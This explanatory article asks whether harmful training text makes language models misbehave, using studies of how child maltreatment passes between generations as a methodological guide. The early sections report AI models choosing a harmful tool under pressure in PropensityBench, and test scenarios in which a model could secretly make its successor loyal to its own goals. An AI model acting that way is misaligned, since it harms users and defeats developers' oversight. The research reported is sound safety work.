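# When exposure to harmful examples in training turns into harmful behavior

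## What exposure and harmful behavior mean for children and for models

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text, and its training text includes a large share of what people have put on the internet. That text contains insults and threats, instructions for making weapons, accounts of fraud, and many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Researchers disagree about what this material does to a model. The worry is that a model trained on examples of harmful conduct may come to produce it.

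People asked the same question about children long before language models existed. The World Health Organization (WHO) lists as a key fact on child maltreatment that an abused child is more likely to abuse others as an adult. It doesn't specify how much more likely, compared with which other children, under what circumstances, or by whose count. *Intergenerational transmission of maltreatment*, an older review from the Australian Institute of Family Studies (AIFS), concludes that most maltreated parents do not repeat what happened to them, and both claims can be true. Claims about models and their training text tend to leave out the same details, and researchers who study families have at least worked out how to ask about them.

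### Maltreatment, transmission and the direction of a study

Child maltreatment means physical abuse, sexual abuse, emotional abuse or neglect of a person under 18. *Patterns of continuity and discontinuity of childhood maltreatment across generations* (Madigan, Turgeon and colleagues, 2025) uses definitions from a 1999 WHO consultation. Physical abuse is actual or potential bodily harm that a parent or another person in a position of trust could reasonably have prevented. Sexual abuse means involving a child in sexual activity that the child does not fully understand or cannot consent to. Emotional abuse includes belittling, threatening or ridiculing a child, and failing to provide a supportive home. Neglect means failing to provide for a child's health, schooling, food, shelter or safety when the family has the means. According to AIFS, the wider a study's definition of maltreatment, the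 stronger the apparent link between generations.

In *Intergenerational continuity of multidimensional patterns of child maltreatment exposure*, Russotti, Warmingham and colleagues (2025) use "transmission" only when a maltreated parent later commits the maltreatment, and "continuity" whenever parent and child are both maltreated, whoever commits it. If a mother was abused by her stepfather and her child is abused by a neighbor, that is continuity but not transmission, because the mother has harmed nobody. Few studies separate the two, which is why Madigan and colleagues pool them. Only transmission is relevant to whether exposure to harmful conduct produces harmful conduct, and a figure for continuity will usually overstate how often this happens.

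Studies also differ in the direction they run. A retrospective study starts from parents who have maltreated a child and looks back at their childhoods. A prospective study starts from people with and without a history of maltreatment and follows them forward. AIFS works through one study both ways, and the difference is startling. Hunter and Kilstrom, in 1979, followed the families of 282 premature or ill infants for a year. In 49 of them a parent reported childhood maltreatment, and 9 of those 49 parents went on to maltreat their child, which is 18%. Among the other 233 families, one did. Now read the same data backward. Ten families maltreated a child and nine of the ten had the history, which is 90%. Both percentages are correct, but the second leaves out the 40 parents who had the same history and had not maltreated anyone by the end of the year. (The 18% may itself be too low, since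 a year is short and the researchers counted only official reports.)

"Retrospective" can also describe the measure of exposure, when researchers ask adults to remember their childhoods, even if the study then follows them forward, as Hunter and Kilstrom's did. These memories are a poor substitute for records made at the time, because the two identify largely different people. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment* (Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues, 2019) pooled 16 studies with 25,471 participants. On average, 52% of the people whom someone had observed as maltreated in childhood did not report it later, and 56% of those who did report it had no matching observation from the time. Neither measure can be treated as the true one, since plenty of abuse is never recorded.

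*Intergenerational transmission of child abuse and neglect* (Widom, Czaja and DuMont, 2015) describes a design that avoids both problems as well as any study has. The researchers started with 908 children from a Midwestern county area whose abuse or neglect was substantiated in court between 1967 and 1971. They matched these children on age, sex, race and approximate social class with 667 others from the same neighborhoods. They followed both groups into middle age and also interviewed some of the participants' own children.

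### Risk ratios and odds ratios

Suppose 100 maltreated and 100 non-maltreated people become parents, and 40 in the first group and 20 in the second maltreat a child. The risks are 40% and 20%. The 20% is the base rate, meaning how often the conduct occurs without the exposure. Dividing the first risk by the second gives the risk ratio, 40/20 = 2.

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. Here the odds are 40 to 60 in the first group (0.67) and 20 to 80 in the second (0.25), so the odds ratio is 0.67/0.25, or about 2.7. A reader who mistakes that for a risk ratio will think exposure multiplied the risk by 2.7, when it only doubled it. If only 4 and 2 parents in each hundred had maltreated a child, the risk ratio would still be 2 and the odds ratio would be 2.04, so the mistake would hardly matter. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti,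 2020) explains that an odds ratio above 1 overstates the risk ratio, and that the gap grows as the outcome becomes more common. Researchers still use odds ratios, partly because they cannot calculate a risk ratio from a study that picks its participants by outcome.

Neither ratio conveys how common the outcome is. George and colleagues point out that 0.2% against 0.1% gives the same risk ratio as 90% against 45%. A ratio can also depend on very few cases. In Hunter and Kilstrom's families it is about 43 because the denominator is one family in 233, and a second such family would have halved it.

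### What carries over to models

Studies of maltreatment across generations are "necessarily nonexperimental" (Thornberry, Knight and Lovegrove, 2012, *Does Maltreatment Beget Maltreatment?*), because researchers cannot assign children to abuse. Maltreated children therefore differ from other children in many ways besides the maltreatment, and researchers can match or adjust for only some of them.

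With models, researchers can run the experiment by training the same program twice, on collections of text that differ only in the material of interest, and comparing the results. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips.

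The research on families thus frames the question about models but doesn't answer it, and its percentages about parents aren't evidence about software. A child is harmed over years by someone the child depends on, while training adjusts numbers so that a program predicts text better. Neglect, which is harm by absence, has no obvious counterpart in a collection of documents. The ways of investigating do carry over. Someone who finds text resembling a chatbot's threat in its training data has done a retrospective study, but trillions of words will include something similar to almost anything. Comparing the chatbot with a model trained without that text is more informative.

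### The stages of training

Models are trained in stages, and the stage at which harmful text enters matters a great deal. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, and each error slightly changes its parameters. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given, in almost any voice.

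The sizes of the training stages are known for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers, led by the Allen Institute for AI, have published the data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens that they chose to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then a shorter stage on long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about 9.

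*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually with more specialized data, and with less data than pretraining but more than post-training. In practice, the phases are not clearly separated. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in their midtraining mix to prepare the model for post-training. Tice and colleagues generally use "pretraining data" for all the unstructured text before post-training, including midtraining data.

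Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect conversations with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. This is the same technique as in pretraining, applied to different text. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 were about safety.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures changes against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, which discourages the new version from drifting further than the pairs require. Demonstrations contain only what the model should write, but pairs also include what it should not write, so harmful text can properly appear in DPO data as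 the rejected answer.

Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from, for example, an automatic check of a mathematical result. The stages and their order vary among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026). OLMo 2 went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage. One version of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without any demonstrations. A finding about "post-trained" models may therefore hold for some of these training sequences but not others.

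In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 550 billion used before it. They suspect this imbalance makes tendencies a model acquires early hard to overwrite. But size alone is weak evidence, because post-training comes last and directly targets how the assistant behaves.

### Capability and propensity

Harmful behavior in a model can mean that the model is able to do something harmful (a capability) or that it tends to (a propensity). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the best allocation and still produce unfair ones because it is biased by gender or age, and making it more skilled would not fix that.

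They also argue that capability and propensity need different scales. More capability never hurts performance on a task, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. For example, suppose a model can choose $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best, but a model that is too timid takes the first and one that is too reckless takes the third. Caution about harmful requests probably works the same way, since a model that refuses everything does no harm but is useless.

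Propensity is the harder of the two to measure, because a model that does no harm may just be incompetent. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving a model two software tools that would complete the same task, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning about the consequences of the harmful one. The safe tool then keeps returning technical errors while deadlines or shortages add pressure. This design rules out competence as an explanation for the model's choice, but the resulting score still depends on the test conditions, and worryingly so on the wording. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time when the tool's name revealed the harm and 59.3% when the name sounded harmless, although the function and the warning were the same.

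Tice and colleagues use a simpler test that works even on base models. They had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 generate 4,174 scenarios from writings on AI safety, each with an aligned choice (roughly, what the developers intend) and a misaligned one. In one scenario, the model being tested is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the current model's goals. They use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behavior that a base model draws on when told to act as a given character, such as an AI assistant. Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data changed this prior, and misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. Choosing an option in a written scenario is weaker evidence than using a tool, but researchers can use the test to compare models that aren't capable enough to act as agents.

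### Four kinds of harmful text

"Harmful text" covers material that could affect a model in quite different ways. One kind is abusive language, such as slurs, threats and harassment, which people fear the model will imitate. This concern is about the model's propensity, since nearly any fluent model could compose an insult.

Dangerous information affects what a model is capable of doing. A protocol for growing a pathogen can be written without rudeness or dishonesty, and a model can learn it and remain polite. The danger arises when somebody asks for the protocol or when the model acts on it.

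Demonstrations of misconduct are examples of bad behavior in the same form as the model's own output, such as answers that deceive the user, code with a hidden security hole, or the log of an agent that cheats on a test. Training on them amounts to using supervised fine-tuning to teach the model misconduct.

Text about misconduct includes descriptions of AI systems misbehaving, from novels with a murderous computer to technical papers on how a model might deceive its developers. Many of the writers meant these descriptions as warnings, but they raise a concern that applies only to models. Developers tell the finished program that it is an AI assistant, so what the training text says about AI assistants can affect what the program predicts it should do. Tice and colleagues call it self-fulfilling misalignment when a model misbehaves because of such text.

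A single document can belong to several kinds at once, such as a short story in which a robot swears at its owner and then explains how to build a bomb. The distinctions still matter because a remedy for one kind may not address another. Tice and colleagues used safety examples in post-training that dealt largely with toxic language and dangerous requests, while their scenarios tested for deception and the pursuit of power. They attribute some of their weaker results to this mismatch.

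Developers have three broad responses to harmful text in training data. Filtering removes the text before training. Labelling keeps the text but marks it as harmful or adds context explaining what is wrong with it. Correction leaves the text unchanged and changes the model's behavior afterwards, mainly through post-training.

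## How often maltreated children go on to maltreat others

### The 30% estimate

The best-known estimate is that 30% of maltreated children, give or take 5 points, go on to maltreat others. Kaufman and Zigler (1987) reached this figure in *Do Abused Children Become Abusive Parents?* by reviewing case histories, agency records and studies that asked people about their own childhoods. They counted physical abuse, sexual abuse and extreme neglect, and put the rate at about six times that of the general population. They also stressed that most maltreated children do not become abusive parents.

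The evidence for the estimate was weak. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Does Abused Child Become Bad Parent?*, the two researchers read more than 40 articles and found rates from 18% to at least 90%. Many of the studies had unrepresentative samples or no comparison group. Hunter and Kilstrom's data give the low figure when we count how many parents maltreated as children went on to maltreat their own, and the high figure when we count how many maltreating parents had been maltreated themselves. Some of the spread therefore probably came from studies measuring these two different rates.

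Dixon, Browne and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2009), in *Patterns of Risk and Protective Factors in the Intergenerational Cycle of Maltreatment*, trace the 30% to three studies, two of which had small samples of high-risk families. One of those two was Hunter and Kilstrom's, with its 49 parents who reported a history. The other, from 1984, carried the most weight: 34% of its severely abused mothers had physically abused their own children. Kaufman and Zigler considered these mothers unusually likely to do so, and reasoned that a more representative sample would come in under a third. The "plus or minus 5" is therefore the width of a judgment and not a calculated margin of error. (The National Research Council's *Understanding Child Abuse and Neglect* (1993) takes a rate of 70% from what seems to be the same 1984 study, presumably on a wider definition.)

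The comparison with the general population was even rougher. Kaufman told the newspaper that an estimated 5% of parents in the general population abuse their children, and dividing 30% by 5% gives the factor of six. But the general population includes parents who were maltreated themselves. Suppose 10 of every 100 parents were maltreated and 30% of those abuse a child. Then 3 of the 5 abusive parents were maltreated, which leaves 2 among the other 90, or 2.2%, and the ratio rises to between 13 and 14. However, the 30% came largely from high-risk mothers, and similar mothers who hadn't been maltreated would probably also have exceeded 5%, so a fair comparison would have given a smaller ratio. The 1987 figures aren't enough to determine which flaw matters more.

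People acted on much higher estimates than these. Kaufman and Zigler's later chapter, *The intergenerational transmission of child abuse* (1989), mentions many media reports that 99% of maltreated children become abusers. Zigler told the Los Angeles Times about a woman who lost custody of her children solely because she had been abused as a child. The judge thought she would inevitably become abusive too. Kaufman knew of another woman who decided not to have children after a professional advised her that the cycle would repeat itself. Even if the true rate were 35%, predictions like these would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

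### Four kinds of family

A transmission rate leaves out families in which parents who were never maltreated maltreat their children. The National Research Council therefore asked researchers to count all four possible outcomes, and Madigan and colleagues have since pooled studies that did. They call families "maintainers" if both parent and child were maltreated, "cycle breakers" if only the parent was, "initiators" if only the child was, and "controls" if neither was.

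They found 65 studies, 30 of them on maltreatment in general, with 76,047 parent-child pairs. Out of every 1,000 pairs, the pooled estimates give 171 maintainers, 236 breakers, 114 initiators and 478 controls (rounding loses one). These are shares of all families, so the 17.1% who are maintainers should not be mistaken for the rate among maltreated parents. That takes one more step:

- Parents with a history number 171 + 236 = 407, and 171 of them have a maltreated child, which is 42%.
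- Parents without a history number 114 + 478 = 592, and 114 of them have a maltreated child, which is 19%.

The risk ratio is 42/19, or about 2.2, and the odds ratio from the same figures is 3.0. An earlier analysis of 142 studies by Madigan's group also found that a history of maltreatment roughly doubled the risk. The 42% is a rate of continuity, so the rate of transmission must be lower.

The largest single study Madigan and colleagues cite, *Who maltreats?* (McKenzie, Thompson and colleagues, 2021), gives very different figures. It used child-protection records on 32,574 parents in Queensland, Australia. In these records, 2.2% of the parents had been maltreated and had maltreated children themselves (maintainers), 6.9% had only been maltreated (breakers), 2.8% had only maltreated children (initiators), and 88.0% appeared as neither (controls). The rate of maltreating children was therefore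 24% (2.2/9.1) among parents who had been maltreated and 3% (2.8/90.8) among the others, a ratio close to 8.

Records from a neighboring state show a similar pattern. Armfield, Gnanamanickam and colleagues, in *Intergenerational transmission of child maltreatment in South Australia, 1986–2017*, linked records for 38,556 mothers and children. Authorities substantiated maltreatment of 970 (22%) of the 4,382 children whose mothers' own childhood maltreatment had been substantiated. They did so for 458 (2%) of the 23,437 children whose mothers had no contact with child protection as children.

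Dixon and colleagues followed 4,351 families with newborns in the English town of Southend-on-Sea for 13 months. Community nurses asked whether either parent had been physically or sexually abused in childhood. Nine of the 135 families with such a history were referred to child protection, compared with 18 of the other 4,216.

| Families | Child maltreated, parent with history | Child maltreated, parent without | Difference in points | Risk ratio |
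|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pooled studies | 42.0% | 19.3% | 23 | 2.2 |
| Queensland | 24.2% | 3.1% | 21 | 7.8 |
| South Australia | 22.1% | 2.0% | 20 | 11 |
| Southend-on-Sea | 6.7% | 0.4% | 6 | 16 |

### Why the rate falls while the ratio rises

The rate among maltreated parents falls from 42% in the top row of the table to 7% in the bottom row, while the ratio rises from 2 to 16. A writer can use the bottom row to alarm readers by quoting the ratio or to reassure them by quoting the rate.

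Official records capture much less maltreatment than surveys do, which explains the falling rates. In the Queensland data, a parent counts as maltreating only if the authorities substantiated harm, or a risk of harm, and held that parent responsible, which can include failing to protect the child from someone else. The records also stop when the parent turns 30, at which point half of the eldest children were 5 or younger. They therefore omit maltreatment that nobody reported or that happened later. The Southend-on-Sea study also missed later maltreatment, because the children were barely a year old.

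However, undercounting doesn't explain the rising ratio if it affects both groups equally. Suppose the true rates are 40% and 20%, and the records include a quarter of the cases in each group. The recorded rates are then 10% and 5%, and the ratio is still 2. To turn the pooled rates into the Queensland rates, records would have to include 58% of the cases among maltreated parents and 16% of those among other parents. This calculation is only an illustration, because the two populations differ.

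Several things could produce this gap. Maltreatment that reached the authorities may have been worse or longer than maltreatment that an adult reports in a questionnaire, and it may have come with poverty and other troubles that last into the next generation. Surveys misclassify some parents, which makes the two groups look more alike and shrinks the ratio. Severe maltreatment may also run in families more strongly than mild maltreatment, and records contain mostly severe cases. Or agencies may keep a closer watch on families they already know, and so detect more of the maltreatment that occurs in them (detection bias).

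The South Australian figures favor severity or close watching as the explanation, because the ratio rises with the gravity of the outcome within a single set of families. Armfield and colleagues also counted children whom the authorities removed from home, a rarer and graver outcome than substantiated maltreatment. The authorities removed 10.7% of children whose mothers had a substantiated history and 0.5% of those whose mothers had no contact. The first rate is half the corresponding rate for substantiated maltreatment, but the ratio between the two groups, about 20, is nearly twice as high.

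The ratio also has a ceiling, because a risk cannot exceed 100%. With a base rate of 19% the ratio can never pass about 5, whereas with a base rate of 3% it could reach 32. Subtracting the rates avoids this problem and gives surprisingly similar results in the first three rows, where a maltreated parent's child is 20 to 23 percentage points more likely to suffer maltreatment. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the researchers used such different measures. Still, the ratio is five times as high in the third row as in the first, even though the number of extra cases per hundred maltreated parents is no higher.

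### Kinds of maltreatment and ways of counting it

The pooled average also hides differences between kinds of maltreatment. Madigan and colleagues separately examined whether a parent's physical abuse, sexual abuse or neglect preceded the same thing in the child. Their percentages for the four groups yield these rates:

| Same kind in both generations | Studies | Parent with history | Parent without | Risk ratio |
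|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse | 27 | 44% | 15% | 2.9 |
| Sexual abuse | 17 | 54% | 27% | 2.0 |
| Neglect | 5 | 31% | 19% | 1.6 |

For sexual abuse, families that continue the cycle slightly outnumber those that break it, though the margins of error overlap. The child's abuser is often someone other than the parent, so this does not mean that most sexually abused parents abuse their children. Madigan and colleagues suggest that some parents with difficult histories find it harder to keep their children away from dangerous people. The neglect figures come from five studies that measured neglect in different ways. Only one study, of 118 people, measured emotional abuse, which is too little data to pool.

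Results from individual studies vary enormously. An earlier review that Madigan and colleagues cite found estimates from 7% to 88%, and they tested which moderators might account for the spread. The strongest were features of the research:

- Studies that asked about both generations at one time found a share of maintainers 18 percentage points higher than studies that followed families over time.
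- Questionnaires about the parent's childhood gave a share 16 points higher than official records and 12 points higher than interviews.
- Samples made up entirely of mothers gave a share about 10 points higher than samples in which 60% of the parents were mothers.

The 18-point gap is larger than the pooled share. If breakers stayed at 24% of families while maintainers fell by that much, from 25% to 7%, the rate among maltreated parents would drop from 51% to 23%, nearly the Queensland figure. Madigan and colleagues suspect reporting bias in the one-time studies, where the same person often describes both generations. A parent who remembers or admits to a harsh childhood may also be more willing to describe harsh treatment of a child.

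Family income, the parent's age, and the child's age and sex did not meet the strict threshold for significance. These factors may still matter, because comparing whole studies is an imprecise way to detect differences between families.

For physical abuse, the share of maintainers was 21 points lower in studies that counted only substantiated abuse of the child. Madigan and colleagues suggest that substantiated cases attract supervision and help, which would make repetition less likely. That is hard to accept as the main reason, because the abuse being substantiated is already the repetition. A simpler explanation is that these studies left out abuse that was never substantiated, which would also fit their 10-point lower share of initiators. But leaving out those cases should also have reclassified some maintainers as breakers, and the share of breakers did not reliably differ, so the studies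 probably recruited different families as well.

### Reading the figures backward

In the pooled data, 171 of the 285 maltreated children (60%) had a maltreated parent. As with Hunter and Kilstrom's families, this differs from the rate at which maltreated parents maltreat their own children, which is at most 42%.

The backward figure depends on how common the history is as well as on how much it raises the risk. If *p* is the share of parents with the history and *R* is the risk ratio, then the share of maltreated children with a maltreated parent is

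*pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.407 and *R* = 2.18, the formula gives 60%. If the history made no difference, *R* would be 1 and the formula would give 41%, the share of parents who had the history. The 60% should therefore be compared with 41%, and the excess is 19 points.

The same formula explains how the ratio can be high even when most referred children don't have a parent who reported a history of abuse. In Southend-on-Sea the ratio was about 16, far above the pooled 2.2, but only 9 of the 27 referred children (33%) had such a parent. Most cases came from other families because only 3% of families there had a history of abuse. In Queensland the corresponding share of children is 44%.

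Early clinicians had little data except on the childhoods of parents who were already abusive. The National Research Council describes a 1968 study in which all 60 abusive parents had been abused as children. That result is compatible with almost any rate at which abused children become abusive parents. It also relied on the accounts of people already identified as abusers, who may have had reasons to say they had been abused.

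News coverage still uses figures calculated backward, from maltreated children to their mothers' histories. Medical Xpress' *Save the mother, save the child* (2021) publicized the South Australian research with a caption reporting that 83% of child abuse involved children of mothers with a history of child-protection contact. "Contact" is a much wider category than substantiated maltreatment, and it covered about 15,100 of the 38,556 mothers. If the 83% refers to substantiated cases, about 15% of the children whose mothers had any contact were the subject of one.

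### Arrests and the "cycle of violence"

Maltreated children might also go on to harm people other than their own children. Widom (1989), in *Child Abuse, Neglect, and Violent Criminal Behavior*, compared arrests among the 908 court-substantiated cases and 667 matched children whom she would later study as parents. All the maltreated children were 11 or younger when the abuse or neglect occurred, so their own delinquency was unlikely to have provoked it. For those under school age, Widom looked for a child of the same sex and race born in the same hospital within a week, and for older children, one from the same school class. She found matches for about three quarters of the cases, and dropped 11 comparison children after learning from court files that they had been abused too.

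She then searched local, state and federal arrest records. Widom and Maxfield repeated the search in 1994, when the participants' average age was 32.5, for *An Update on the “Cycle of Violence”* (2001).

| Arrests | Maltreated, about age 26 | Comparison, about age 26 | Maltreated, age 32.5 | Comparison, age 32.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a juvenile | 26.0% | 16.8% | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| As an adult | 28.6% | 21.1% | 41.6% | 32.5% |
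| For a violent crime | 11.2% | 7.9% | 18.1% | 13.9% |

The risk ratio for violent arrest was 1.4 at first and 1.3 six years later, well below the ratios for parenting. The arrest rate rose by more than half over those six years, but only because people had more time to be arrested. Even then, more than four in five of the maltreated group had no arrest for violence. Researchers who repeated the design in Washington State with 877 cases from the early 1980s found that maltreated children were about 3.1 times as likely to have a violent arrest, so the Midwestern ratio does not hold everywhere.

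The results for men and women again show how a ratio depends on the base rate. By 1994, 8.2% of maltreated women and 3.6% of comparison women had been arrested for a violent crime, a ratio of 2.3. For men the rates were 28.4% and 24.2%, a ratio of 1.2 that was not statistically significant. Yet the difference was nearly the same for both sexes, at 4.6 percentage points for women and 4.2 for men. Maltreated men did have more violent-crime arrests per person than comparison men, although the share with at least one was barely higher.

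The first set of results in *The Cycle of Violence* (Widom, 1992) only partly supports the idea that children copy the violence they suffer. Of those who had suffered only physical abuse, 15.8% were later arrested for a violent crime, compared with 12.5% of those who had suffered only neglect. Neglect gives a child no violence to imitate, so imitation cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison is also less reliable than it looks, because the physical abuse group had only 76 members, 12 of whom were arrested for violence. Another 70 children had suffered both physical abuse and neglect, and their rate was 7.1%, slightly below that of the comparison group.

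After adjusting for age, sex and race, Widom still found more arrests for violent crimes among physically abused and neglected children, but age, sex and race each predicted these arrests better than maltreatment did. For adult arrests of any kind, the adjusted odds ratio was 1.72. With a base rate of 20%, that odds ratio corresponds to a risk of about 30%. Actual rates ranged from 4% among the youngest white women in the comparison group to two-thirds among the oldest Black men in the maltreated group. Arrest records also reflect whom the police choose to arrest, so these gaps don't directly measure differences in conduct.

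The cohort did not support the narrower claim that began this line of research, that maltreated children become abusive parents. In another paper on the same people, Widom found that the maltreated group had no higher rate of adult arrests for child abuse or neglect. But arrests were a weak test of the claim, because few parents who harm a child are ever arrested for it, and many participants were still in their twenties and might not yet have had children. Widom did not properly test the claim until her 2015 study of the same people.

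## Whether the cycle of maltreatment is real or an effect of measurement

Some reviewers of the research on families conclude that maltreatment does pass from parents to children, though only in a minority of families. Others suspect that much of the link between generations comes from how researchers recruit families, ask about childhood and count harm.

### The case for a real but modest effect

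*Testing the cycle of maltreatment hypothesis* (Madigan, Cyr and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest body of evidence for a real effect. This meta-analysis pools 142 earlier studies covering 227,918 parent-child pairs. It estimated how strongly maltreatment in one generation predicts maltreatment in the next, whereas the 2025 analysis by Madigan's group estimated how many families fall into each category.

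They converted every result to Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the 80 studies of maltreatment in general, *d* averaged 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.37 to 0.54. Multiplying *d* by 1.81 gives approximately the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so 0.45 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.3.

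Assink et al. (2018), in *The intergenerational transmission of child maltreatment*, pooled 84 studies and found a somewhat stronger link, with an odds ratio of 2.99. If 19% of children whose parents were not maltreated are maltreated themselves, the two odds ratios imply rates of 35% and 41% for children whose parents were.

Few risk factors predict maltreatment better than a parent's own history of being maltreated. van IJzendoorn, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues (2019), in *Annual Research Review*, combined existing meta-analyses and got a *d* of 0.47 for that history, compared with 0.41 for violence between partners and 0.34 for low socioeconomic status. The ranking is useful, but it doesn't independently confirm the cycle, because it draws on the same kind of studies.

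Madigan and colleagues also tested whether poor methods create the link. They scored each study's quality from 0 to 13. The 12 best studies gave a *d* of 0.38, the 15 weakest gave 0.36, and the 53 in between gave 0.50. If the skeptics were right, the best studies should have shown a smaller effect than the weakest.

However, by their coding, only one of the 80 studies had measured the parent's childhood maltreatment prospectively, so they could hardly tell whether prospective measurement matters. They evidently did not count every use of old records as prospective. Assink et al. did find smaller effects in better studies, along with signs of bias in the literature, and they advise caution about their own estimate. They kept 285 separate results from their 84 studies, which may have made it easier to detect a pattern.

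### The case that weak methods produce much of the link

Ertem et al. (2000), in *Intergenerational continuity of child physical abuse*, derived eight standards from a hypothetical experiment that randomly assigns children to abuse. They applied these standards to the ten studies of physical abuse that had a comparison group. Five studies did not guard against faulty memory and detection bias, five did not ensure that the comparison parents had never been abused themselves, and six did not state whether the parent in the study was the one who harmed the child.

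One study met all eight standards and found a risk ratio of 12.6, but its confidence interval, 1.8 to 87, is too wide to show how large the increase is. The study that met six found a ratio of 1.05, or practically no effect. These results leave the question open and are a poor basis for rejecting transmission.

Thornberry and colleagues extended the list to 11 standards and applied it to all kinds of maltreatment. The standards included a representative sample, different informants for the two generations, and at least five years of follow-up. A search of about 1,000 titles produced 47 usable studies. None met all 11 standards, and Madigan and colleagues report that the studies met fewer than five on average. Most of the 47 found a link, but the more rigorous studies had mixed results.

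One of those stronger studies, by Renner and Slack, examined 1,005 low-income mothers in Illinois. They tested about 16 combinations of what a mother had suffered and what an agency later reported her for. Only one showed a statistically significant link, about as many as chance alone would produce in 16 tests at the usual 5% threshold.

Madigan and colleagues object that counting significant results is a poor way to combine studies, because significance depends heavily on sample size. Suppose 30% of maltreated parents and 15% of other parents maltreat a child. In a study with 40 parents in each group, the expected numbers are 12 and 6, and that difference is not significant. With 400 in each group, they are 120 and 60, and the difference is clearly significant. Counting significant results would treat the first study as a failure and the second as a success, although the rate among maltreated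 parents was twice as high in both.

A study can meet nearly every standard and still be useless because of the one it fails, so a total score can mislead. Widom's 1989 comparison of arrests for child abuse received the highest score in Thornberry and colleagues' review, 10 out of 11, but arrests were so rare (1.1% and 1.0% of the two groups) that the comparison could not test the hypothesis either way. Madigan and colleagues' quality scores, which they adapted from the review's list, have the same problem.

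### Three sources on the same families

Widom, Czaja and DuMont tried to settle the question in 2015 by following up the 908 children with court-documented maltreatment and their 667 matched comparisons. They interviewed 649 of them at an average age of 47, and 697 of their offspring at an average age of 23. They also searched child protection records for the original participants and their children. They could then compare, within the same families, what agencies had on file, what parents admitted and what the offspring remembered.

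| Source and type of maltreatment | Maltreated group | Comparison group | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency report: any type | 21.4% | 11.7% | 2.01 (1.42–2.85) |
| Agency report: physical abuse | 6.9% | 5.4% | 1.26 (0.75–2.12) |
| Agency report: sexual abuse | 7.7% | 3.4% | 2.31 (1.24–4.30) |
| Agency report: neglect | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.06 (1.42–3.01) |
| Parent's admission: physical abuse | 26.4% | 23.9% | 1.01 (0.67–1.54) |
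| Parent's admission: sexual abuse | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1.69 (0.56–5.08) |
| Parent's admission: neglect, first scale | 53.2% | 51.4% | 1.02 (0.72–1.45) |
| Parent's admission: neglect, second scale | 41.7% | 29.0% | 1.83 (1.25–2.67) |

An interval that includes 1 means the data do not reliably show a difference. Agencies had received reports on nearly twice as many people in the maltreated group as in the comparison group, but the parents' own accounts differed reliably between the groups on only one of the two neglect scales.

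The offspring's answers fell in between. The groups did not reliably differ on four measures of physical abuse. On one measure of sexual abuse, 13.0% of the maltreated parents' offspring reported it, compared with 4.0% of the other offspring. The remaining sexual abuse measures showed smaller differences that could be due to chance. Maltreated parents' offspring reported more neglect on two of the three measures (69.0% against 59.0%, and 48.1% against 40.1%), though the second difference was barely statistically significant.

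Lying by parents could hide a difference between the groups only if parents who had been maltreated lied more. Dropout could also explain the mismatch. The agency figures cover 1,147 people, or 73% of the original sample, while the parents' interviews cover 41%. If the parents with the most serious problems were the hardest to find again, agency files would include them and the interviews would not. Widom, Czaja and DuMont found that people in the maltreated group were not significantly more likely to miss the last interview, which makes this explanation less likely. But different kinds of people could still have dropped out of each group.

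### How detection bias could double the recorded rate

Widom, Czaja and DuMont consider detection bias as the explanation for the mismatch. Among parents who admitted maltreating a child, 30.9% of the maltreated group had an agency report, compared with 15.0% of the comparison group. Among offspring who said they had suffered maltreatment, the figures were 29.3% and 15.4%.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 parents in each group maltreat a child. With those detection rates, agencies would have reports on 18.5 parents per hundred in the maltreated group and 9 in the comparison group. The recorded rate would double even though the parents behaved identically. The choice of 60 makes no difference, because the recorded rate is the true rate (*m*) multiplied by the share of cases that agencies detect (*q*):

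recorded ratio = (*m*₁/*m*₀) × (*q*₁/*q*₀)

The recorded ratio was 21.4/11.7, or 1.83, and the ratio of detection rates was 30.9/15.0, or 2.06. Dividing the first by the second gives a true ratio of 0.89, assuming that no report was false and that agencies detect parents who admit maltreatment at the same rate as parents who deny it. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that people maltreated as children were less likely than others to maltreat, but detection bias of this size could account for the whole difference in the records.

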